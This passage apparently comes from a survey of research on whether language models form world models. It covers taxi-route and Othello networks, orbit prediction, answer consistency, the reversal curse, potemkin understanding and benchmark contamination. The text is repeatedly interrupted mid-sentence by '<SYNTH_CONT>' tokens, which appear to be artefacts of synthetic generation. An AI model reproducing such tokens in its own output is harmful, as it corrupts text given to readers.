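To show what such scores mean, the researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 of each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map had streets marked "northwest" that ran east, and others that passed over several blocks like flyovers. For comparison, the researchers added random wrong turns to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded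 that the network's errors were not just random slips in describing a correct map.

The practical test was a detour. At each step, with a certain probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let it carry on. They made sure that the destination was still within reach. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
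| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the replacement was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the random-walk network scored 0.51 at the highest rate. What the networks trained on shortest routes had learned works only on routes they would have generated themselves, whereas a driver who knew the streets could still find the way after a wrong turn.

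Random walks reach out-of-the-way parts of the map, which probably explains much of the third network's advantage. But that network also had about thirty times as many training routes as the first and was about seventeen times larger, so the study can't show how much the type of route mattered. Training methods matter too, and two papers changed what the networks predict during training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports more compact inner states and better planning on the random walks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and more robust detours on the shortest routes.

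### An accurate map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. From the activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They also activated the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.

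The network also uses this map. When the researchers changed its activations to place the taxi, in effect, next to its destination, the network's next turn led there at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Counting a single success is a lenient standard, but the result would be hard to explain if the network didn't use the map.

The network failed because it has to store thousands of intersections as directions in a list of 1,600 numbers, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true location weakens, the overlap can make the signal for another intersection stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal there. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns have similar directions, but others produce an illegal turn. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending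 on the type of failure.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of training positions were like this, compared with 5.4% of positions in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Detours put the taxi in the same conditions, because the least likely turn nearly always leads away from the destination.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct intersection. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, making the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still gave the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. For this network, a low score mostly reflects how hard the rest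 of the ride is, and is weak evidence that the network failed to recognise that two routes had met.

This also weakens the argument from the reconstructed map. The comparison map came from correct routes with wrong turns added at random places. The network's errors instead come from acting as if it were at a different intersection, which could distort a reconstructed map much more than random errors would.

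The network still gives bad directions when there are many detours. These findings concern the network that did best in the original tests, so they don't show that the two networks trained on shortest routes, which failed after far fewer detours, have an equally good map.

### Othello and a seating puzzle

Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the Othello networks from the original study. Both looked similar on the older tests. The network trained on random legal games, whose internal board representation had been successfully edited by researchers, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction scores. It kept making legal moves even when half of its moves were replaced. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall. When 10% of its moves were replaced at random, only 5% of its games remained valid.

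To test general-purpose language models, the researchers used a puzzle about three people and three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leads to the same state as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so exactly the same further statements should be possible after either. They asked eight models whether a further statement was possible.

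| Model | Solves the full puzzle | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution, but it gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly four out of five pairs of equivalent descriptions. The test is strict, because each pair comes with up to five further statements and fails if the verdicts differ on any of them. A model that tracked the seats correctly but got 10% of its verdicts wrong, independently each time, would disagree with itself on 18% of statements and pass only about 37% of pairs with five statements. A low score therefore shows that a model is unreliable on equivalent descriptions, but not that it has no record of the seats.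 The models tested are also long out of date.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines what a trained network learns from new examples. A few examples don't determine how to treat new cases, so the network must extrapolate in some way. Its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another is its inductive bias. If the network has learned a world's states, it should extrapolate according to those states.

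The lift makes the method easy to follow:

1. Train a network to predict commands for the lift.
2. Give each floor a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Train the network further on 100 command sequences, each with the label of the floor it leads to.
4. Ask for the labels of new sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Two sequences that lead to floor 2 should always get the same label, while a sequence that leads to floor 2 and one that leads to floor 3 should often get different labels. The study scores both on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. For a world like the lift, but with a third command for staying put, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Nearly all the commands the two networks had predicted were legal.

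The networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves, such as floors 2 and 3. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole Othello board, the boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. Beckmann and colleagues found that in the taxi network, too, the directions representing intersections with the same legal turns lie close together. Training a network to predict the next move does little to keep such states far apart.

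Training on Othello games taught the transformer something useful about the board, though the probe's scores hardly showed it. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training had not helped. But it did help with tasks that depend on the board. For example, the trained network correctly identified which colour had more disks 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

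### Planets without gravity

The best-known result of this second study concerns orbits. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravitation, which produced those orbits, says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and had a program search for the simplest formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), with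 no distance in it at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so this tested whether the models would detect the law in the data, not whether they had learned it.

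Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original network received its data. The network split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate word, so it began with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Even after training, a linear function of these words explained only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

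Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise in training, which stopped small errors from building up. What the networks learned then depended on how much of the orbit they could use:

| Positions available | Force readable from activations (R²) | Shape of the ellipse readable (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

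R² is the share of the variation that a linear probe accounts for. Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and extend it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it has to work out how the planet's path bends, as Newton did using forces. Fitting an ellipse gives better predictions over long stretches, so training doesn't favor using forces unless researchers restrict the history.

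The objection is partly right. Transformers can learn an orderly account of orbits, and a tester who looks only for forces may miss an account based on something else. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model that somebody has specified. But Liu and colleagues confirm that a transformer with a long history doesn't learn Newton's account on its own.

Their evidence for a "Newtonian" network is also weaker than it looks. Over a short time step, the force on the planet is nearly proportional to

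next position − 2 × current position + previous position

The last two terms are the network's input and the first is its output. A network that predicts the next position well must therefore contain the force in a form that a linear probe can read. This world model would not be emergent by the standards Li and colleagues set. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the original test, in which the network had to use what it had learned on a new task.

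### Language models that must keep or write a world

Apart from the seating puzzle and the small test with orbits, all these results come from networks that researchers trained for the purpose, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Tests of 2026 language models instead make the model produce an explicit record that a program can check.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model run a simulated world while a story arrives in instalments. In one scene, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The model has to record each event with software tools, including steps the story leaves out, such as the courier handing over the card. It gets one score for the events and objects it records and another for their causes, order and timing. A model that records the open gate but omits the handover can therefore gain marks on the first score and lose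 marks on the second.

On the nine cases that all eight models attempted, they scored 0.69 to 0.81 for events and objects and 0.51 to 0.74 for the relations between them. Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest on both. Scores fell as the researchers gave the models less of the world in advance. On average, the models met 68% of the causal requirements in the easiest version and 36% in the hardest, where they got only a map. Another language model judged which events had taken place, so some of these scores may be wrong.

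The models also had to predict how a world would change. When they had the exact rules but no feedback, their score for predicted changes fell from 0.68 to 0.44 over a run. With only a rough description of the rules and no feedback, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. When they had the rough description but learned the true state after each action, it stayed at about 0.4. No model scored above 0.25 when predicting the world 48 time units ahead. These models do much better when something else keeps track of the world's state for them. The eight models tested did not include the strongest available by late 2026, so the figures don't show how well the best current systems can do.

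Such a record is hard to score. In an example from *MEMWM* (2026), a clean mug is on the countertop and an apple is inside a closed fridge. If a model swaps the two, its description contains exactly the same words, so a score based on shared words would be perfect. An exact-match test would reject a correct description in different words. The paper instead extracts the facts from each description and compares those. On a simulated household, small models trained for the task scored between 0.29 and 0.89 by this measure.

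In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, describe a whole world as a formal game. Each description lists the players, states, possible actions and probability of each outcome, so a planning program can use it directly. For nine simple games with known rules, each model wrote three versions from the same instructions.

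Of the 135 versions, 134 were free of internal errors, but only 28 matched the researchers' version exactly. The average match was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5 made no internal errors but had the lowest average match, 0.17, because it added too much. In one game with two bid levels, it allowed four, although the instructions ruled out inventing any, and its version had 101 states.

The repeated requests come close to a direct test of coherence, since the situation was identical each time. All three versions had the same structure in only 15 of the 45 combinations of model and game. In a separate set of scenes, the structure also varied with the country named as the setting. For a workplace dispute, Llama 3.3 wrote a world with 8 states when the scene was in India and one with 16 when it was in the United States. But there was only one version for each country, so the difference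 may be due to chance.

Part of the mismatch may be harmless. One writer may use two states where another uses one, and both can be right if the same continuations are possible from the two states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests merging such states before comparing, and Djaffal and colleagues plan to do this. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the games, and a model that could check its work might not have invented extra bids.

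### Whether behaviour or the inside decides

Vafa and colleagues (2024) judge whether a model has recovered a world by its behaviour alone. It has done so if, after every text that leads to a given state, it can produce all the legal continuations and no others. Li and colleagues look inside the network instead. Their tic-tac-toe lookup table never makes a mistake, so it has recovered the game by Vafa and colleagues' definition, even though it has no model of the game by Li and colleagues' definition.

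The random-walk taxi network is the opposite case. It fails the behavioural definition because it sometimes makes illegal turns and treats equivalent routes differently. Yet its activations contain an accurate map that affects where it goes, which is what Li and colleagues require. Both sides could therefore be right about the facts, since they use the same name for different properties and a network can have either one without the other.

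Which definition to use depends on what somebody needs to know. A taxi company needs to know whether passengers will arrive when a road is closed, and the detour test shows that better than any probe. Behavioural tests also work on models whose activations are secret, but the tester must already know the rules of the world and can try only a sample of the possible texts. Somebody who wants to adapt a network to a new task needs to know how it learns from a few examples, which the inductive bias probe tests.

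An engineer who has to repair the network needs to examine its internals, because the behavioural scores alone suggest that it has the wrong map and needs retraining. If it instead fails to track the taxi's location late in long rides, the engineer should first try the easier fix of starting a new list of directions every few dozen moves, with the taxi's current intersection as the origin.

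## Consistency between answers to related questions

Tests of coherence compare different texts that lead to the same state. A tester can also ask several questions about one text and check whether the answers are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together. The same check works for questions about the wider world, such as who somebody's mother is, where there is no text to vary.

### Four kinds of related question

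At the end of the boxes puzzle, the apple is in Box 1. Suppose a system gives that answer when someone asks which box the apple is in. Four kinds of related question can then reveal a conflict:

| Kind | Related question | Consistent answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | Where is the apple now? | Box 1 |
| Reversal | What does Box 1 contain? | Any list that includes the apple |
| Negation | Is it false that the apple is in Box 1? | No |
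| Consequence | Is the apple still in Box 0? | No |

To test consistency across rewordings, researchers often use ParaRel, which *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced. It covers 38 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings each. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) measures consistency only for relations with one right answer, such as a person's birthplace. If somebody has two children, a system asked to name one could give a different name each time and be right both times.

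Reversing a question takes care, because swapping the two halves of a sentence can change its meaning, as when "a peach is a fruit" becomes "a fruit is a peach." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if it uses the proper inverse relation. For a married man and woman, for example, the inverse of "husband of" is "wife of."

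### Measuring agreement

The usual measure for rewordings is the share of pairs of answers that match. For n answers,

agreement = matching pairs / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose a system receives five wordings of a question about the capital of Australia and answers Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra and Sydney. Five answers make ten pairs. Three pairs match on Canberra and one on Sydney, so agreement is 4/10, or 0.4.

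Some answers will match by chance, especially when there are only two options. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here A is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. If somebody answers "yes" half the time, Aₑ is 0.5, and an agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. If they answer "yes" 90% of the time, Aₑ is 0.82, and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.17.

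### Consistent answers can be wrong

The capital of Australia is Canberra, so a system's first two answers to the question can fall into any of four cells:

| | Answers agree | Answers conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer right | Canberra, Canberra | Canberra, Sydney |
| First answer wrong | Sydney, Sydney | Sydney, Melbourne |

When a question has one right answer, conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong. In the example with five answers, at most three can be right. Agreement proves much less, because a system can give the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", all five times.

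Accuracy and consistency tend to rise together. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared language models trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens of text. Both accuracy and consistency across rewordings rose with each increase in training text.

But a system can answer consistently without representing what it answers about. A program that always prints "Sydney" gives consistent answers to reworded questions, though it doesn't even represent which country they are about. Its answers to questions about consequences would reveal this, but a program could pass that test too if it stored matching answers to all four kinds of question, as in Block's imaginary machine.

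### People contradict themselves too

If representing something required perfect consistency, people would often fail. Chidichimo and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people in surveys, so they compared nine models with human respondents:

| Test | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer to a reworded yes-or-no question about values | about 85% | 100% for eight models, about 90% for Llama 4 Scout |
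| Same answer when a questionnaire repeats an item word for word | about 73% | 54% for Qwen3.8-27B, 99% for Gemma 4; seven of the nine above people |
| Answers to two opposite statements about oneself that conflict | about 8% | 24% for Qwen3.8-27B, about 21% for Llama 4 Scout |
| Belief falls at least once as scientists' agreement rises from 50% to 99% | about 48% | 0% for all nine |

The perfect scores in the first row overstate the models' consistency. Each model received all the wordings in one request and wrote its answers as one list, so it could match later answers to earlier ones. The human figure comes from only 64 people. Rewordings were classed as equivalent by a fixed rule rather than by a panel of readers, so some people may have noticed a real difference in meaning.

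Some conflicts in the table are not contradictions. Somebody who is quiet at work and talkative with friends can agree with opposite statements about themselves. A person might also be suspicious of a claim that 99% of scientists support.

Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to repeated items about 93% of the time, well above the human rate, but it contradicted itself on opposite statements far more often than people did. A high score on one kind of consistency is therefore poor evidence of another.

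People sometimes contradict themselves, and we don't conclude that they have no record of their opinions or of the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Millière and Rathkopf's term "anthropocentric bias" for several mistakes in judging models, including holding them to standards that people wouldn't meet. Perfect consistency is such a standard. Some consistency is still necessary. If a system's answer about the apple changed at random with the wording of the question, the answer couldn't depend on a record of where the apple is.

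### Models that learn a fact in only one direction

The best-known inconsistency in language models concerns reversed questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Because the facts were new to the models, the researchers could control whether the name or the description came first in training.

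They took GPT-3, which had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it further on three sets of 30 facts, each in 30 different wordings. In one set the name always came first, and in another the description always came first. The third set gave facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The researchers then asked about the first two sets, using new wordings. For the largest version of GPT-3, the share of right answers was:

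| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50.0% is lower partly because answers had to match word for word, which is harder for a description than for a name.)

When the question gave a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than another name picked at random from the training facts, so it had not learned even a weak reverse link. The result was the same with larger models, a different model family and a training set of 40,000 texts.

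Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people by asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It got 79% right, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for the child of each parent, it was right for 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. The researchers asked the reverse question only about parents GPT-4 had already named, so the gap is larger than the difference between 79% and 33%. GPT-4's makers may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, which would lower the score, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

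The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt rather than only in the training data. When the prompt included a sentence about an invented celebrity, four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% on the reverse question in seven of eight tests and 96.7% in the other. The boxes puzzle doesn't test for this failure, because all its facts are in the prompt, where attention can find the object from the box or the box from the object.

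### Why the reverse link is missing

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models learn. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" adjusts a model's weights to make the description more probable after the name, but does not reward making the name more probable after the description.

Models would still learn a fact in both directions if their training text stated it both ways. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that most things are mentioned rarely, so even the whole internet may give many facts in only one order. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

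The training task matters too. GLM learns by filling in gaps, using the text on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the fault lies in how models represent names. They trained ordinary transformers on artificial facts in which each person was a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. The training data contained both directions of every fact for most of these people and only one direction for the rest. They then tested the models on the missing direction. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so always ranking it first would give 1 and always ranking it second would give 0.5. The models scored 0.81 to 0.98, which shows that transformers can learn to reverse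 facts from ordinary training.

Wang and Sun propose two reasons why real names make this harder. One is that a model represents Mary Stone in its early layers when her name is in the question, but in its later layers when her name is the answer. Nothing ensures that the two representations match. The other is that people with similar names interfere with each other in training. If a is a model's representation of one person, a training step changes it by

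Δa = −η(‖α‖² gₐ + (α · β) g_b)

Here α and β are the activations that the two names produce in the layer below, gₐ and g_b are the directions in which changing each person's representation would increase the error, and η is the step size. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1, so the other person's correction affects this person's representation half as strongly as this person's own correction does. If the two names' activations did not overlap, α · β would be 0 and neither correction would affect the other person's representation.

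### Answering both ways without a single fact

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from nearly 0% to 50% by changing only the training data. But a model that answers in both directions may still store the fact separately for each one.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined two methods that hide parts of a sentence and train a model to restore them. One method uses the words on both sides of a gap. The other places a copy with gaps before the full sentence and then trains the model on ordinary next-word prediction. In the last column, training never hid the entity that the reverse question would ask for:

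| Facts | Using both sides | Copy with gaps | Either method, without hiding that entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relations between artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models answered reversed questions only if their training had also included the reverse direction, predicting the first entity from the second.

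The activations for a fact were also far from those for its reverse. If the models derived one from the other by a fixed linear step, the difference between the two sets of activations should have a recognizable pattern. But with the copy method, a linear probe couldn't distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. With the other method, the probe mostly confused it with the difference between two facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store a fact and its reverse as two entries, though they acknowledge that a more complicated, nonlinear link could exist.

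### Where recent models stand

The failure is much smaller in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer to the direct question is whatever comes second in the source text, here the club, and the answer to the reverse question is the band.

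They distinguish storing a fact from knowing it. If g(q) is the share of a model's tries at question q that are right, then

stored: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that include the original Wikipedia context

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions, two direct and two reverse

By this definition, knowing a fact requires answers that are both correct and consistent. The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them did. On the facts it had stored, GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

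The test for storage slightly favours direct questions, because it also asks for whatever comes second. GPT-5 passed the test on nearly every fact, so this bias can explain little of the gap. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller still in current models.

### Stating a concept and misapplying it

Models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of legend.

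They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and report these failure rates:

| Task | Reported rate | Answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
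| Edit something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 1.

From this they draw a conclusion about exams in general:

1. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
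2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding.
3. Models answer such questions correctly and still misapply the concept.
4. So models misunderstand in ways that people don't, and exams written for people are not valid tests of models.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise that people who can define a concept can also use it. It argues that students often memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the study did not test people on the same tasks. The post also objects to the doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first of the three rates, but the post halves all three, so its figure of 20% for writing and editing is too low.

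A model could also fail some of the tasks for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. One prompt asked for an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". For psychology, models had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third, and hired experts judged the results. This is less of a concern for the task of deciding whether something is an example of a concept, but more than a quarter of those answers were still wrong.

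Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate request whether the text was an example. In about 32% of cases, GPT-4o's answer conflicted with what it had been asked to write. The rate for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, was less than 2%.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, in these models, a correct definition was a poor sign that the model could apply the concept. *PotARCin* (2026), a set of abstract puzzles, builds on this finding by testing a skill in several ways. It is still unknown whether people would show a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it.

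The size of the gap also depends on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models on what characters in a story know or believe, and then on questions that require applying that knowledge. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on the first kind of question and 27.5% on the second. On another, the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher on the second kind.

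### What a contradiction shows

A contradiction about a matter of fact shows that one of the answers is wrong, but not why. The system may have no single record that it uses for both answers, it may have a record that it can retrieve for only one of the questions, or it may have misread a question.

SHRDLU can use the same line, (#CONTAIN :BOX :B4), to answer both what is in the box and where the pyramid is, so those two answers can't conflict. If a language model stores the two directions of a fact separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest, its answers can agree for years and then conflict when further training changes only one entry.

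A printed telephone directory works in only one direction. A reader can quickly find the number for a name, but has to go through the names to find out whose number it is. If the reader is given four possible names, though, checking them takes a minute. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, which did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when choosing from a list of possible answers. They take this as a sign that the models have learned the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it. But a model with a one-way record could get the same result by checking each option in the forward direction. Reasoning before answering may help for the same reason, if the model generates candidates and then checks them.

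A system that misreads a question can appear ignorant or inconsistent. In the survey comparison, models had to rate the statement "Tell the truth" as a description of a person. In 478 of 512 requests, Gemma 4 asked for a phrase to rate, apparently because it took the statement as an instruction. Rewording the question is the obvious way to check for misreading, and it also helps to classify errors.

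The models had stored the facts about the invented celebrities in a form that only one kind of question could use. They answered in the forward direction, so the information wasn't missing. Misreading can't explain their failure in reverse, because they failed on ten different wordings and didn't make the right name any more probable. The misapplied concepts are harder to diagnose, because a model that defines a haiku correctly but writes a bad one may have memorised the definition, or it may have the right rule and be bad at counting syllables.

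## Telling representation from memorisation and guessing

A correct answer about a haiku, a celebrity's mother or the contents of Box 1 may come from memorised text, from a shortcut or lucky guess, or from a representation of the thing itself. To find out which, testers change the question in a way that should affect the model's answers under one explanation but not under another. The right change depends on what the model might have memorised.

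### Three degrees of memorisation

A model can have met the exact question before, many questions like it, or only a fact that happens to settle it:

| What the model has stored | Example with the boxes | A change that should expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The item | The puzzle about the apple and the watch, with its solution | Any change that alters the answer |
| The template | Thousands of boxes puzzles with other objects | A new structure, such as two objects with the same name |
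| A fact | Eggs usually end up in bowls | An invented word, or a story in which the fact is false |

Templates are hard to classify as either representation or memorisation. Someone who has done enough long division has also learned a template, and we say they know how to divide. "Memorised" fits better when a template works only on cases like those in training and fails on one that looks the same but needs a different step. CodeLlama's removal mark is closer to memorisation, since it stops working once two boxes hold a pill.

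### How test questions leak

Language models train on text from the web, where many test questions also appear. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes four ways for a test to leak and explains which safeguards fail against each. In a direct leak, the training data contains the question and its answer, perhaps translated or reworded. In a derivative leak, it contains only the source of the question, such as the article it was based on. In a temporal leak, the model trained on text written after the event it is asked to predict, so it can recall the outcome. In a distributional leak, the question is new, but the training data contains so many similar ones that the model can answer without the intended reasoning.

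Developers often look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. This can miss all four kinds of leak. *Benchmark Contamination* cites an experiment in which reworded test questions got past such a filter, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even if a developer deletes every version of a question, the answer may survive in fragments of solutions, in discussions or in text that another model generated.

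Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can show a model part of a question and see whether it supplies the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models reproduce complete questions and reference answers from a set of 20 benchmarks that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. That correction may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions anyway. The reproductions are strong evidence of a leak, but a model that can't reproduce a question may still have learned its answer.

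### What each kind of test can rule out

Testers have several ways to get around stored text and shortcuts, and none of them excludes everything:

| Design | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freshly written questions | Recall of those items | Known templates and facts |
| New names and numbers, with the same structure and difficulty | Recall of the original answer | A known template |
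| Altered rules, such as arithmetic in base 7 | Reciting the usual answer | Practice with the altered rule |
| Invented words | Facts about the things named | Shortcuts based on word order |
| Minimal pairs, in which one changed word flips the answer | Any shortcut that ignores that word | Shortcuts that use it |
| Blind baselines, which withhold the key information | Answering from the rest of the question | How the model uses the information |

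The most direct remedy for a leak is to write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a program to write them, then hid parts of them and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill the gaps. The models succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some hidden parts correctly, perhaps because the program's questions followed a pattern, so even a new question can be partly predictable.

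### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a family problem that most children could solve. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. In general, if she has M sisters, he has M + 1.

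Every model answered each of four versions, all with small numbers, at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 1 brother and 4 sisters. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and some never got it right. The usual mistake was to answer M, the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself.

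To check that the models could handle the parts of the problem, the researchers asked three other questions about Alice's family: how many siblings she has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. They chose the numbers so that the right answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2. Models did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared, so the original difficulty was not in reading or adding the numbers.

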